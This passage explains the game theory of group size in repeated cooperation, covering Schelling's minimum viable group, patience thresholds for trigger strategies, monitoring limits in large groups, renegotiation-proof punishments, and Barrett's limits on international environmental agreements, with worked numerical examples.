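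The players cannot reduce the minimum by contributing less, because every unit costs the same. If k players each contribute half a unit, each gets 0.5 + 0.2k, which is more than 1 only if k is above 2.5, as before. Where costs rise gradually, two players may be enough. In Ray and Vohra's model of pollution control, each of n regions chooses an amount of control, z, which benefits every region by z and costs the region that provides it z²/2. A region acting alone provides 1, so without an agreement each region gets n − 1/2. Two regions that maximise their joint payoff provide 2 each. Total control is then n + 2 and each of the two pays a cost of 2, so each gets n, a gain of 1/2 however many regions there are. Ray and Vohra assume that members sign binding contracts. In a repeated game, the fear of losing that 1/2 would have to keep the members cooperating instead.

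### Schelling's k

The idea of a smallest group that gains is much older than type-k equilibrium. The economist Thomas Schelling developed it from the example of ice hockey players, who went without helmets when they could choose for themselves. According to the Taipei Times (2005), they almost always favoured a rule requiring helmets when they voted in secret. Schelling used the example again in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), but his analysis first appeared in an earlier article.

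*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling 1973) extended the prisoners' dilemma to n players. All players have the same two options and payoffs, and one option is better for each player whatever the others do. But each player is better off the more of the others choose the worse option. Finally, there is a number k, greater than 1, such that if k or more players choose the worse option, they are better off than if everyone had chosen the better one, and if fewer than k do so, they are not. The contribution game fits this definition with k = 3.

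Schelling called a group viable if it has at least k members, assuming nobody else cooperates. If k equals n, an agreement is worthwhile only if it includes everybody. If k is smaller, a group can gain even though its members resent the free riders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* uses a similar test. It treats cleaner air as a collective good for a subgroup if all the members would rather each pay a bit extra than have none of them pay.

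Schelling compared cooperation with the outcome in which everybody makes the individually better choice, which is the stage-game Nash equilibrium. His k is therefore based on the Nash test, whereas Li and Kendall's inequality uses the minimax payoff. His definition also did not depend on repetition, since members might cooperate because of an enforceable contract, coercion or a golden rule. We can use k to identify which groups are worth forming, and trigger strategies are one way to sustain them.

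Several viable groups can exist at once. If three of the ten players agree to contribute, the other seven get 2.2 each. If three of those seven also contribute, each of the three gets 6 × 0.4 = 2.4, so they gain by forming a second group. Three more players then gain by forming a third, which leaves the tenth player with nobody to form a group with.

Schelling noticed that a group can also be so large that the rest have no reason to cooperate. Suppose the fund pays out only on the first six units. If three players contribute, a second group of three can raise its members' payoffs from 2.2 to 2.4 by contributing too. But if four contribute, the outsiders already get 2.6 each, and the members of a second group could get at most 2.4.

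### How the minimum depends on the number of outsiders

In the contribution game, the minimum viable size would still be three if there were a hundred players, because the outsiders take nothing away from the insiders. The same is true of a lighthouse that costs 100 and is worth 15 to each shipowner. Seven owners gain by sharing the cost, whether there are ten owners in the area or a thousand. Schelling showed that other situations behave differently. In whaling, the number of vessels outside the agreement matters. If enough of them hunt without limit, the others gain nothing by restraining themselves, however many they are.

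The minimum group size can even rise faster than the population. In another of Schelling's examples, a harbour clogs when more than 40 vessels operate, and members of an agreement operate only a third of the time. With 100 owners, the agreement needs 90 members, who have 30 vessels out at once, and the ten outsiders bring the total to 40. With 120 owners, all 120 must take part, so adding 20 owners raises the minimum by 30.

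In Barcelo and Capraro's second game, each player can pay a cost c to create a fixed benefit b, which is divided equally among the other N − 1 players. A group of k cooperators gains if b(k − 1)/(N − 1) is more than c, so k must be more than 1 + (N − 1)c/b. They set b at $0.30 and c at $0.10, so the smallest group that gains has 2 members when there are two players and 5 when there are eleven.

### Members with unequal costs or benefits

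Schelling assumed identical players but allowed a player with twice the influence on others and twice the sensitivity to them to count as two. In the contribution game, this would be a player who contributes two units and gets 0.8 for every unit in the fund. With one ordinary partner, the fund holds three units. The large player gets 2.4 for a contribution of 2, and the ordinary player gets 1.2 for a contribution of 1. Both gain, so two people are enough here because together they count as three players.

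Let cᵢ be player i's cost of contributing one unit and rᵢ what i gets from each unit in the fund. If all k members contribute one unit each, member i gains only if krᵢ > cᵢ, which means k > cᵢ/rᵢ. This must hold for every member, so k must be greater than the highest cᵢ/rᵢ in the group.

Suppose that five of the ten players get 0.6 from each unit and the other five get 0.2. A unit still costs 1 and is worth 4 to the ten players together. Two high-benefit players can now form a group on their own, since each gets 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which is more than the cost of 1. But a low-benefit member gains only if k is more than 1/0.2 = 5, so a group that includes one needs at least six members.

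Side payments can relax this limit. The table shows the case where two high-benefit players bring in one low-benefit player and everyone else keeps their money.

| | Each high-benefit player gets | The low-benefit player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the two high-benefit players contribute | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| All three contribute | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| All three contribute, and each high-benefit player pays 0.45 to the third | 1.35 | 1.50 |

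Without payments, the low-benefit player does worse than if nobody contributed. With them, all three players do better than in either of the first two rows. The low-benefit player also passes the leaving test, provided that the payment stops when the contribution does. When members can make such payments, the group only needs its members' total benefits to exceed their total costs. Payments don't help two identical players in the original game, who together get 1.6 for a cost of 2.

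When members are unequal, a large agreement can also achieve little. *Asymmetries in international environmental agreements* analyses a model in which countries differ in how much they gain from emissions and how much pollution harms them. Large agreements can be stable in this model even without side payments, but only if they include countries that gain a lot from emitting and suffer little from pollution. These countries contribute hardly anything, so including them brings only small gains.

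Payments matter even among identical players when a few contributors would be better than many. Suppose the fund in the original game pays each player 0.4 for each of the first two units and only 0.05 for each further unit. Two contributors maximise the total payoff, at 16, but they get 0.8 each while the others get 1.8. Without payments, contributors gain only if there are at least seven of them, and with seven the total is 13.5. Schelling described this problem, where any viable group is inefficiently large, and suggested that compensation or taking turns could solve it. If each of the eight others pays 0.1, the two contributors get 1.2 each and the others 1.7. If all ten take turns to contribute, two at a time, everyone averages 1.6.

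Either solution turns more players into insiders, because the group has to police them in the same way as its contributors. A player who pays 0.1 in every round would gain by keeping the 0.1, and a player whose turn it is to contribute would gain by skipping that turn.

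## How group size changes the patience and information required

Three contributors out of ten each gain 0.2 per round from their agreement, and the patience test shows whether so small a gain can stop them cheating. Suppose each contributed unit pays m to every player, k insiders contribute, and any breach ends the agreement forever. An insider gets C = mk from cooperating. A cheat keeps one unit and still collects m from each of the other k − 1 units, so D = 1 + m(k − 1). After the breach everybody keeps, so P = 1. The test δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P) becomes

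δ ≥ (1 − m) / (m(k − 1)).

The table gives the results for m = 0.4.

| Insiders (k) | One-off gain from cheating | Loss in each later round | Lowest δ that sustains the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 3.0 | about 0.17 |

A bigger group makes cooperation easier to sustain because each extra member adds 0.4 to what a cheater loses in every later round, while the gain from cheating stays the same. For two insiders, the formula gives a threshold of 1.5, which no player's δ can reach, because two is below the minimum viable size. The formula does not depend on the number of outsiders.

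With a hundred insiders, the threshold is about 0.015. Pecorino (1999), in *The effect of group size on public good provision*, found in a more general model that the critical discount factor also falls towards zero as the group grows, if the level of provision is fixed.

### Diluted benefits and growing temptations

The formula changes if players have to share the benefit. Suppose the fund multiplies each unit by r and divides the result equally among all n players, so that m = r/n. With r = 4 and n = 10, this is the original game. The threshold for k insiders is now

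δ ≥ (n − r) / (r(k − 1)),

and the insiders gain only if k is more than n/r. The minimum viable size therefore grows with the population: 3 out of 10, 26 out of 100 and 251 out of 1,000. A group of ten needs a δ of 0.17 if it is the whole population and 0.44 if there are twenty players. Among forty players, no δ below 1 is enough.

If everybody contributes, the threshold is (n − r)/(r(n − 1)), which rises towards 1/r as n grows. For r = 4, it is 0.17 with ten players and 0.24 with a hundred, and it stays below 0.25. Full cooperation gives each player 4 at any group size, so the loss from punishment stays at 3. The gain from cheating rises from 0.6 with ten players towards 1, because each player gets back less of their own unit as the group grows. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, make this point about public goods experiments that dilute the benefit,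 and add that theory gives no general relationship between group size and the patience required.

In some games, group size does not change the patience required for cooperation. Haag and Lagunoff (2002), in *On the Size and Structure of Group Cooperation*, studied a prisoners' dilemma in which each member chooses a single level of cooperation, from 0 to 1, towards everyone else and receives the sum of the payoffs from each pairing. Suppose two full cooperators get 2 each, a lone defector gets 4, a lone cooperator gets −1 and two defectors get 0. In a group of n, the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment are both n − 1 times as large as for a pair, so full cooperation requires a δ of at least (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5 at any size.

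Group size also matters when some members are more patient than others. For example, if two players have discount factors of 0.7 and 0.2, and each player's cooperation level must stay the same in every round, the most they can sustain is 0.69 for the patient player and 0.33 for the impatient one, an average of 0.51. If the group doubles to two players of each kind, the patient players can cooperate fully and the impatient ones at 0.35, an average of 0.68. Each patient player now has a patient partner as well as impatient ones. Haag and Lagunoff proved that larger groups do better in this way if the members who cooperate only partly are patient enough on average, and if a player loses less by cooperating with a defector than they gain by exploiting a cooperator.

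A cartel is a case where more members make cheating more tempting. In Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, n firms sell the same product at the same unit cost. If they compete, the price falls to cost and nobody makes a profit. If they agree on a higher price, they share the total profit equally. A firm that charges slightly less wins every customer and takes practically the whole profit for one round, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. With a total profit of 1, C is 1/n, D is 1 and P is 0, so

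δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With equal shares, two firms need a discount factor δ of at least 0.5 to sustain a cartel, three need about 0.67 and ten need 0.9. Each new firm reduces every member's share, so a member has less to lose from a price war and more to gain by undercutting. If shares are unequal, the firm with the smallest share, s, is the most tempted to undercut and needs a δ of at least 1 − s. The cartel also has to include every firm that could supply the whole market, since an outsider could undercut it.

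The table compares the four games when all the players cooperate.

| Players | Fixed benefit (m = 0.4) | Diluted benefit (r = 4) | Haag and Lagunoff's game | Cartel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.0015 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.999 |

Even the cartel thresholds are not always hard to meet. Ivaldi and colleagues convert them into interest rates, and a cartel of n firms survives if the rate per round is at most 1/(n − 1), which is 11% for ten firms. If firms set prices monthly and the interest rate is 1% a month, up to 101 firms could collude. Ivaldi and colleagues also give a simpler reason why large cartels are difficult, which is that more firms have to agree on a price and on each firm's share.

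Pecorino and Temimi (2007), in *Public good provision in a repeated game*, found that small costs of taking part inevitably break up large groups that lobby for a tariff, but that cooperation can survive these costs when members directly consume a good that is fully divided among them.

### Doubts about the other members

These thresholds assume that each member expects the others to cooperate. Martínez-Martínez and Normann worked out how much patience N players need if they are unsure of this. Their reasoning also applies to the contribution game. Suppose each insider thinks that every other insider will follow the trigger strategy with probability one half, independently of the rest, and will otherwise keep the money from the start. The agreement then survives the first round only if all k − 1 others follow it. Contributing costs 0.6 now and brings 0.4k − 1 in each later round if the agreement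 survives, so it pays if

(1/2)ᵏ⁻¹ × (0.4k − 1) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.6.

The lowest δ that sustains cooperation is 0.92 for three insiders, 0.89 for four, 0.91 for five and 0.99 for ten. Larger groups have more to gain, but a single defector is enough to end the agreement, and beyond four members this risk outweighs the extra gain. When insiders are more confident that the others will cooperate, the group size that requires the least patience is larger. If each insider gives the others a 90% chance of cooperating, ten insiders need a δ of only 0.34, and the threshold rises only beyond twelve.

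### What the members can see

Group size also affects how much members know about one another. Wolitzky (2012), in *Cooperation with Network Monitoring*, studied players who see some of the others' actions perfectly and the rest not at all. When a player sees a breach, they stop cooperating, and players who see this stop too, so the punishment spreads. If each member's benefit from a contribution doesn't shrink as the group grows, larger groups usually do better, because cooperation depends on how many players the punishment reaches and how soon. Smaller groups usually do better if the benefit is diluted, since cooperation then depends on the fraction of players reached.

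In one of Wolitzky's examples, players stand in a circle and see only their two neighbours, and a contribution of x is worth √x to each of the others. At δ = 0.9, the most each player can be induced to contribute is 54 with 11 players, 204 with 31 and 321 with 101. With 1,001 players it is only 324, because punishment takes so long to spread round the circle that the most distant players barely affect the incentive to contribute. If the benefit is divided by the number of players, the maximum contribution falls from 0.45 with 11 players to 0.03 with 101.

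Accidents make larger groups harder to police. Suppose each member has an independent 1% chance of failing to contribute by mistake in any round, and the others can see that somebody failed but not who or why. In a group of k members, the probability of a round without a lapse is 0.99ᵏ, which is 97% for 3 members and about 61% for 50. If any lapse ends the agreement, it ends after about 34 rounds on average with 3 members, and after two or three rounds with 50.

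The threshold for δ also rises, because a member's contribution preserves the agreement only if nobody else lapses. The new threshold is the old one divided by 0.99ᵏ. With a fixed benefit of m = 0.4, the threshold for 50 insiders is still only 0.05, because they would lose so much if the agreement ended. With a diluted benefit of r = 4 and everybody contributing, the threshold is 0.39 for 50 players and 0.66 for 100. For 141 or more players, no δ below 1 is enough.

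A larger group can improve the payoffs from cooperation but worsen the information about shirking. *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods* (Wang and Zudenkova, 2014) studies a game in which members are sometimes unable to contribute, one contribution is enough for everybody, and members see only whether someone provided the good. With more members, it is more likely that somebody can help when a given member can't, but less likely that anyone will notice if one able member shirks. Suppose each member is able to contribute 30% of the time, contributing costs 1, the good is worth 10 to each member who is unable to contribute and nothing extra to the others, and punishment is permanent. The lowest δ that sustains cooperation is then 0.57 for two members, 0.44 for three, 0.45 for four, 0.81 for ten and 0.99 for twenty.

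### Information per member

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, derived a general limit on cooperation in large groups with accidents. In their model, each player's outcome depends on their own action and on chance, which acts independently on each player. For example, a player who means to contribute might fail to. Everyone then sees a public signal that depends only on the outcomes, such as a full list of who contributed or just the total in the fund.

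The information in the signal is measured by its channel capacity, C, a standard quantity in information theory. This is the most that seeing the signal can reduce uncertainty about the players' outcomes, on average. A signal with two possible values has a capacity of at most ln 2, or about 0.69, however many players there are. A complete list of N players' contributions has a capacity of up to 0.69 × N. With 1,000 players, the per-capita channel capacity, C/N, is at most 0.0007 for the two-valued signal and 0.69 for the list.

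The proof that cooperation fails when C/N is too small has three steps:

1. If a player's action has a large effect on the signal, the signal must contain a lot of information about that player's outcome.
2. Because the accidents are independent, the information about the individual players adds up to no more than C. The average player therefore accounts for at most C/N and has little effect on the signal.
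3. The others can reward or punish a player only through the signal. If the player barely affects it, future rewards and punishments provide little incentive, unless the player is very patient.

The result is an upper limit on ε, the average amount that players could gain in a single round by switching to their selfish choice:

ε = κū × √( δ/(1 − δ) × C/N ).

Here ū is the range of a player's payoffs, and κ depends only on how common accidents are. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that κ = √2(1 − 2π)/π, where π is the smallest probability of any outcome after any action. In a large contribution game with diluted benefits, a contributor gains about 1 by keeping the unit, so ε is roughly a limit on how often the average player contributes. This limit is close to zero if C/N is much smaller than the discount rate, 1 − δ, and no equilibrium can then support much more than selfish play.

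This limit shows how the requirements grow with group size, but it is loose for any particular group. If accidents happen 1% of the time, the signal takes two values, r = 4 and δ = 0.9, the limit rules out an average contribution rate above one half only in groups of more than about 12 million players. It also assumes that the range of payoffs stays bounded as the group grows, which is false in the game with a fixed benefit of 0.4 because each new contributor increases the amount everyone can lose.

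How demanding the condition is depends on how the members observe each other. If they see only a market price, the state of a shared resource or a team's total output, C stays fixed as the group grows, so 1/(1 − δ) must grow at least in proportion to N. Online marketplaces such as eBay rate each seller separately, so C grows with the number of players, and group size is not an obstacle because the information per player stays the same.

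Players who have no temptation to cheat need no monitoring. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of one seller, who might deliver poor quality, and many buyers, who gain nothing by deviating. Only the seller needs to be monitored, however many buyers there are. Outsiders who play their best replies also need no monitoring. Averaging the inequality in the proof over the k insiders alone replaces C/N with C/k. A small group in a large population therefore needs only enough information about its own members.

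### Punishing one member or punishing everyone

Sugaya and Wolitzky also proved a near converse, which shows that patient players can cooperate with little more information than the minimum. Suppose an audit in each round makes each player's outcome public with probability η, independently of the others. C is then roughly proportional to ηN. Cooperation is impossible if (1 − δ)N/C is large, and possible if (1 − δ)N(ln N)/C is small. The two conditions differ only by the factor ln N, which is about 7 for a thousand players and 14 for a million.

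The factor comes from how the players earn rewards. They divide the game into long blocks of rounds, and each player's audits during one block determine that player's payoffs in the next. Very rarely, a player's total becomes too high or too low for the payoffs in the next block to match. That player then has no incentive to cooperate, and everyone's behaviour has to change for the rest of the block. With more players, this is more likely to happen to at least one of them, so they must be slightly more patient to keep the risk small.

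This scheme rewards and punishes players separately, whereas many trigger strategies punish everyone together, as in a price war. Sugaya and Wolitzky call equilibria with collective punishment co-linear, because the players' future payoffs always move in fixed proportion to one another. They proved that co-linear equilibria allow cooperation in large groups only if 1/(1 − δ) is exponentially large relative to N, even if everyone can see exactly who contributed.

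The diluted game with r = 4 and a 1% lapse rate illustrates the result. The players can do better by ending the agreement only when the number who fail to contribute in the same round reaches a threshold, rather than after a single lapse. For 1,000 players, the best threshold is 14. The table gives the lowest δ under the best threshold for each group size.

| Players | Average lapses per round | Lowest δ with the best shared punishment |
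|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.99994 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | less than 10⁻²⁰ below 1 |

One contribution affects the group's future only if it decides whether the number of failures reaches the limit that triggers punishment. This is unlikely in a large group, so the punishment must be severe to deter cheating. But chance alone can also produce enough failures to trigger it. To keep this rare, the limit must be well above the average number of failures, which makes one contribution even less likely to be decisive. The punishment must then be more severe still, and even the most severe one, the permanent loss of cooperation, is enough only if the players are extremely patient.

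Punishing members individually does not solve every problem caused by group size. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) showed in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* that voluntary contributions to a public good are impossible in large populations if some players may be of a type that never contributes, even if the group can reward individuals with money.

Sugaya and Wolitzky use the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-backed cartel, as their example of a large group that punishes cheaters individually. Its more than 7,000 members make over 90% of Canada's maple syrup. The federation monitors each producer's sales, and rule-breakers can face searches, fines, loss of their syrup and eventually seizure of their farms. Members do not seem to fear that one producer's cheating will start a price war.

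## The largest credible group, and why outsiders stay out

A punishment that ends cooperation for everybody also hurts the players who carry it out. If one of the ten contributors cheats and everyone keeps their money from then on, each gets 1 per round instead of 4. No player can gain by abandoning this punishment alone, but if the players can talk, one may propose overlooking the offence and starting again, and all ten would gain by agreeing. A player who expects to be forgiven in this way has little reason not to cheat.

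### Punishments that members would call off

In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), Farrell and Maskin argued that such threats are inconsistent. The players would not have made the agreement unless they believed they could cooperate, and one act of cheating gives them no reason to stop believing it. Farrell and Maskin therefore looked for agreements whose punishments the players would never all want to call off.

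An equilibrium prescribes a plan for the rest of the game after every history of play. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if the players never all prefer one of these plans to another. The ten players' agreement fails this test because they all prefer the plan for unbroken cooperation to the plan that follows a breach.

A punishment can pass the test if it rewards the punisher. In Farrell and Maskin's version of the prisoners' dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. Suppose that a player who cheats must cooperate in the next round while the victim defects, after which both cooperate again. The victim has no reason to forgive, because the punishment round brings 3 and forgiving would bring only 2. The cheat accepts −1 because refusing would only postpone the punishment. Over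 the two rounds, cheating brings 3 − δ and cooperating brings 2 + 2δ, so the agreement holds if δ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as under the threat of permanent defection.

In other games, punishing another player also hurts the punisher. If two firms sell the same product and compete on price, for example, a firm that punishes its rival by cutting its price also cuts its own profit. Without renegotiation, sufficiently patient firms could sustain any division of the monopoly profit that gives both of them something. Farrell and Maskin found that with renegotiation each firm must get at least about 32% of that profit. If the firms choose quantities instead of prices, each must get more than a ninth. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) later found an error in a step of Farrell and Maskin's general proof and repaired it under slightly stricter conditions.

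Even players who defect forever, whatever happens, pass the weak test, because they have only one plan and so nothing to compare it with. Farrell and Maskin therefore defined a stricter test. An equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof if none of its plans gives everybody less than another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium would. Some games have no such equilibrium.

Theorists also disagree about what players could renegotiate to. Members might reason that if they forgive one cheat they will have to forgive the next, so they can't really return to the old cooperation. Farrell and Maskin describe a more lenient test by David Pearce, in which a punishment stands unless another plan would leave everyone better off even at that plan's worst moment. Under this test, very patient players lose almost nothing to renegotiation. Farrell and Maskin doubted that their concepts suited games with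 more than two players, where only some players might renegotiate.

### Barrett's limit on group size

Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, nevertheless applied the idea to agreements among N countries. Each country either cooperates or defects. When z countries cooperate, a defector gets bz and a cooperator gets −c + dz. Cooperating costs c, and each cooperator adds b to every defector's payoff and d to every cooperator's payoff, including its own. Barrett assumed that c > d ≥ b > 0. If we subtract the 1 that each player gets without an agreement, the contribution game has this form with c = 1 and b = d = 0.4.

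Permanent punishment fails at any group size, even two, because members get 0 each while it lasts and would get dN − c each if they resumed cooperating. Tit-for-tat, in which each player copies what the other did in the previous round, also fails. After a single lapse, two players who both follow it take turns defecting forever. Fujita and Takashima (2016) show in *Literature Review of Repeated Game Analyses on International Environmental Agreements* that this halves their average payoff, so a patient player would rather break the rule and cooperate.

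Barrett used a strategy called Getting-Even, in which a player cooperates unless they have defected less often than some other player. If one member defects once, all the others have defected less often, so they defect in the next round while the defector cooperates. Everyone has then defected once, and cooperation resumes. The table shows three insiders in the contribution game, where the seven outsiders always keep their money.

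| Round | What the insiders do | The cheat gets | Each other insider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three contribute | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | One cheats, two contribute | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | The cheat contributes, the other two keep | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 and later | All three contribute | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The two punishers get 1.4 in round 3 but would get 1.2 if they forgave the cheat, so they prefer to punish. The cheat goes along with the punishment if δ is at least 0.75, the same threshold as under permanent punishment. At δ = 0.75, one round at 0.4 deters a player just as well as a permanent fall from 1.2 to 1.

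Barrett's limit follows from comparing the punishers' two options in a group of N. During the punishment only the cheat cooperates, so each punisher gets b. If they all forgive the cheat, each gets dN − c. They will punish only if b ≥ dN − c, or

N ≤ (b + c)/d.

The reward for punishing is b regardless of the group's size, while the reward for forgiving grows with each additional member. Barrett gave three numerical cases.

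| b | d | c | (b + c)/d | Largest number that can fully cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 149 | 150 | 150 |

In the second case, Barrett's assumptions about the game hold only if there are six or seven countries, so full cooperation is impossible.

The condition b ≥ dN − c also caps each member's gain from the agreement, dN − c, at b, the benefit that a single cooperator provides to a defector. In the third case, 150 countries can cooperate, but each bears a cost of 149 for a net gain of 1. If there were 150 countries in the first case, full cooperation would bring each of them 446, but it could not last. Barrett concluded that large numbers of countries can sustain full cooperation only when they gain little from it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had already found in two models that agreements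 achieve little when many countries share a resource.

In the contribution game the limit is 1.4/0.4 = 3.5.

| Insiders (k) | Each gets by cooperating | Each punisher gets during the punishment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | Members do better with no agreement |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Members gain and are willing to punish |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Members would rather forgive |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.4 | Members would rather forgive |

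A group is viable only if k is above 2.5, so three is the only size that meets both conditions. The same happens whenever b equals d, because the lower limit is then c/d, the upper limit is c/d + 1, and the only whole number between them is the minimum viable size. The upper limit reverses the effect of group size in the contribution game. Under permanent punishment, ten members need a δ of only 0.17 and three need 0.75, but only the group of three would go through with its punishment.

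### Why outsiders stay out

In Barrett's second model, countries first choose whether to sign a treaty, then the signatories jointly decide whether to cooperate, and finally the other countries decide individually. Barrett assumed that signatories always keep their word so that he could study recruitment separately from enforcement.

The outsiders always defect. The signatories cooperate if doing so benefits them as a group, which requires k > c/d. In the ten-player game, they contribute if there are at least three of them.

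| Insiders | Each insider gets | An insider who leaves gets | Each outsider gets | An outsider who joins gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

If one member leaves a group of three, the other two would lose by contributing, so they stop, and the leaver gets 1.0 instead of 1.2. A member who leaves a group of four gets 2.2 instead of 1.6, because the other three keep contributing. For the same reason, no outsider wants to become the fourth member. The treaty therefore stops growing when its membership reaches the smallest whole number above c/d.

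Outsiders earn 1 more than insiders, so every player would rather stay out if three others join. The model does not determine which players become members unless they choose in a known order. Barrett noted that the early movers then stay out and leave the later ones to join, so if the ten players decide one after another, the first seven refuse and the last three sign.

The three cannot credibly recruit the others by announcing that they will contribute only if all ten do. If the other seven believed this, each of them would join, since 4 is better than 1. But once somebody refuses, the remaining players gain by going ahead without them. Punishment in the repeated game faces the same obstacle, because members of a large group would rather forgive a cheat than stop cooperating.

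Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, describes a well-known result, "m = 3", which says that at most three countries join an environmental agreement when benefits and costs have a standard linear-quadratic form. Ray and Vohra's pollution model, in which control costs z²/2, is an example. Each of the k members provides k units of control and each outsider provides 1. With n regions, a member gets k²/2 + n − k. If that member leaves, the others cut their control to k − 1 each, and the leaver gets (k − 1)² + n − k + 1/2. Staying is at least as good if

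(k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0,

so the group can have no more than three members. With ten regions, a member of a group of three gets 11.5 whether they stay or leave, and a member of a group of four gets 14 by staying and 15.5 by leaving.

The limit of three does not depend on the size of the costs and benefits, whereas Barrett's limit can be 2 or 150. In Barrett's game, if one pivotal member leaves, all the others may stop cooperating, and the minimum viable size determines when this happens. In the pollution model, the others reduce their efforts only a little, so a member who leaves keeps most of the benefit.

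Harstad shows that a coalition may grow larger if its members also invest in green technology and decide how long the agreement will last. Countries invest less if they expect to renegotiate soon, because those that have already invested tend to get stricter emission limits. A small coalition may still prefer a short agreement, hoping that more countries will join the next one. An outsider therefore has more reason to join if staying out would lead to a short agreement and low investment.

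Barrett and Harstad disagree about whether joining or complying is the harder problem. Barrett argues that a member can do no more harm by cheating than by leaving, so a group that can stop its members leaving can also stop them cheating. Harstad points out that a cheat can expect the others to keep their promises until they notice the cheating. In the contribution game, Barrett is right about players who hardly discount the future, as his argument assumes, but Harstad is right about less patient ones. Players with a δ of 0.6 would join a group of three if their promises were binding, since each is pivotal, but they would cheat if they had to be trusted, because the threshold for complying is 0.75.

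Outsiders can also do worse than insiders. *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts* (Miller and Watson, 2025) studies a public-goods game in which members of a fixed coalition pay outsiders to contribute. Outsiders contribute more and earn less than otherwise identical insiders. In Barrett's model, outsiders do better than insiders because nobody can pay them or charge them for what they receive.

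### Threats that fail because the others can do without the cheat

The pivotal member also appears in research on networks. *Collaboration in Social Networks* (Dall'Asta, Marsili and Pin, 2011) studies a game in which each player can pay a cost X to give 1 to each of their neighbours, and gets nothing back from their own contribution. Suppose three players are all linked to one another, and players 1 and 2 threaten to stop contributing if player 3 stops.

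If X is less than 1, players 1 and 2 cannot credibly threaten to stop contributing when player 3 stops. They can still get 1 − X each by contributing to each other, and they get nothing if they both stop. Player 3 can therefore contribute nothing and collect 2 in every round. If X is between 1 and 2, the threat is credible because players 1 and 2 would lose by contributing only to each other.

Dall'Asta and colleagues concluded that players should make their contributions depend on only a few of their neighbours. Let γ be the number of neighbours who would stop contributing if a given player did. Their condition for a stable arrangement is

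X ≤ γ < X + 1.

The first inequality makes cheating unprofitable, and the second makes the punishment credible. These are Barrett's two limits in another form, since a member of a group of k has k − 1 fellow members. The threats must also be mutual. If player 1 punishes only player 2, player 2 only player 3 and player 3 only player 1, each would do better to keep cooperating with the remaining partner than to punish.

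The cost of contributing, X, determines how far a defection spreads. When X is below 1, the network divides into separate pairs, and one player's defection affects only their partner. When X is between 1 and 2, the cooperating players form closed loops. At higher costs, cooperation needs a large share of the network, and a single defection can end it entirely. These results assume very patient players who consider only the direct effects of a defection, not the further defections it might set off.

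### Ways to sustain more cooperation

Barrett's limit of three applies to players who contribute their whole unit. A larger group can hold if its members contribute less, an arrangement Barrett later called a consensus treaty. According to Fujita and Takashima, each of n members can gain at most b²(n − 1)/c from such a treaty. For the ten players this is 0.16 × 9 = 1.44, which they reach if each contributes 0.48 of a unit.

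After a breach, the cheat contributes a whole unit for one round and the other nine cut their contributions to 0.4. The fund then holds 4.6 units, so each punisher gets 0.6 + 1.84 = 2.44, the same as in normal rounds, and has no reason to forgive. The cheat gets 1.84. All ten must be extremely patient to reach this limit, but even at somewhat lower contributions they can do better than under an agreement among three, which gives its members 1.2 and the outsiders 2.2. They still get much less than the 4 each that full contributions would bring.

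Another solution is to form several groups. *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control* (Asheim, Froyn and colleagues, 2006) compares one global treaty with two regional ones, in which only members from the cheat's own region punish. Two treaties can double the number of participants. In the contribution game, two groups of three give each of the six members 2.4. If one member cheats, the other two in that group keep their money for a round while the cheat and the second group contribute. The two punishers get 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6 each, so they are willing to punish. A third group of three would work the same way, bringing the number of contributors to nine.

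*International environmental agreements with the formation of multiple coalitions* extends this to any number of groups in a model with the same linear-quadratic form as Ray and Vohra's. Groups of two or three can cooperate if δ is at least 1/2. In a group of three, the punishers get as much by punishing as by forgiving, and in a group of four they would forgive. Countries can also differ from group to group, provided those in the same group are alike.

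Froyn and Hovi showed in 2008 that a single large group can also do this, if it lets only some of its members punish. Fujita and Takashima call the strategy Penance-m: after a breach, m members defect for one round while everybody else, including the cheat, cooperates. If b equals d and the players are very patient, m must satisfy

c/b − 1 < m ≤ c/b.

The number of punishers, m, must be large enough to deter cheating but small enough that the punishers prefer punishing to forgiving. In the contribution game, m must be more than 1.5 and no more than 2.5, so there are two punishers. If all ten players are supposed to contribute and one cheats, the two punishers each get 1 + 8 × 0.4 = 4.2 in the next round, instead of the 4 they would get by forgiving, and the other eight players each get 3.2. The agreement holds if δ is at least 0.75. This threshold is the same for any group of three or more,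 because two members always do the punishing.

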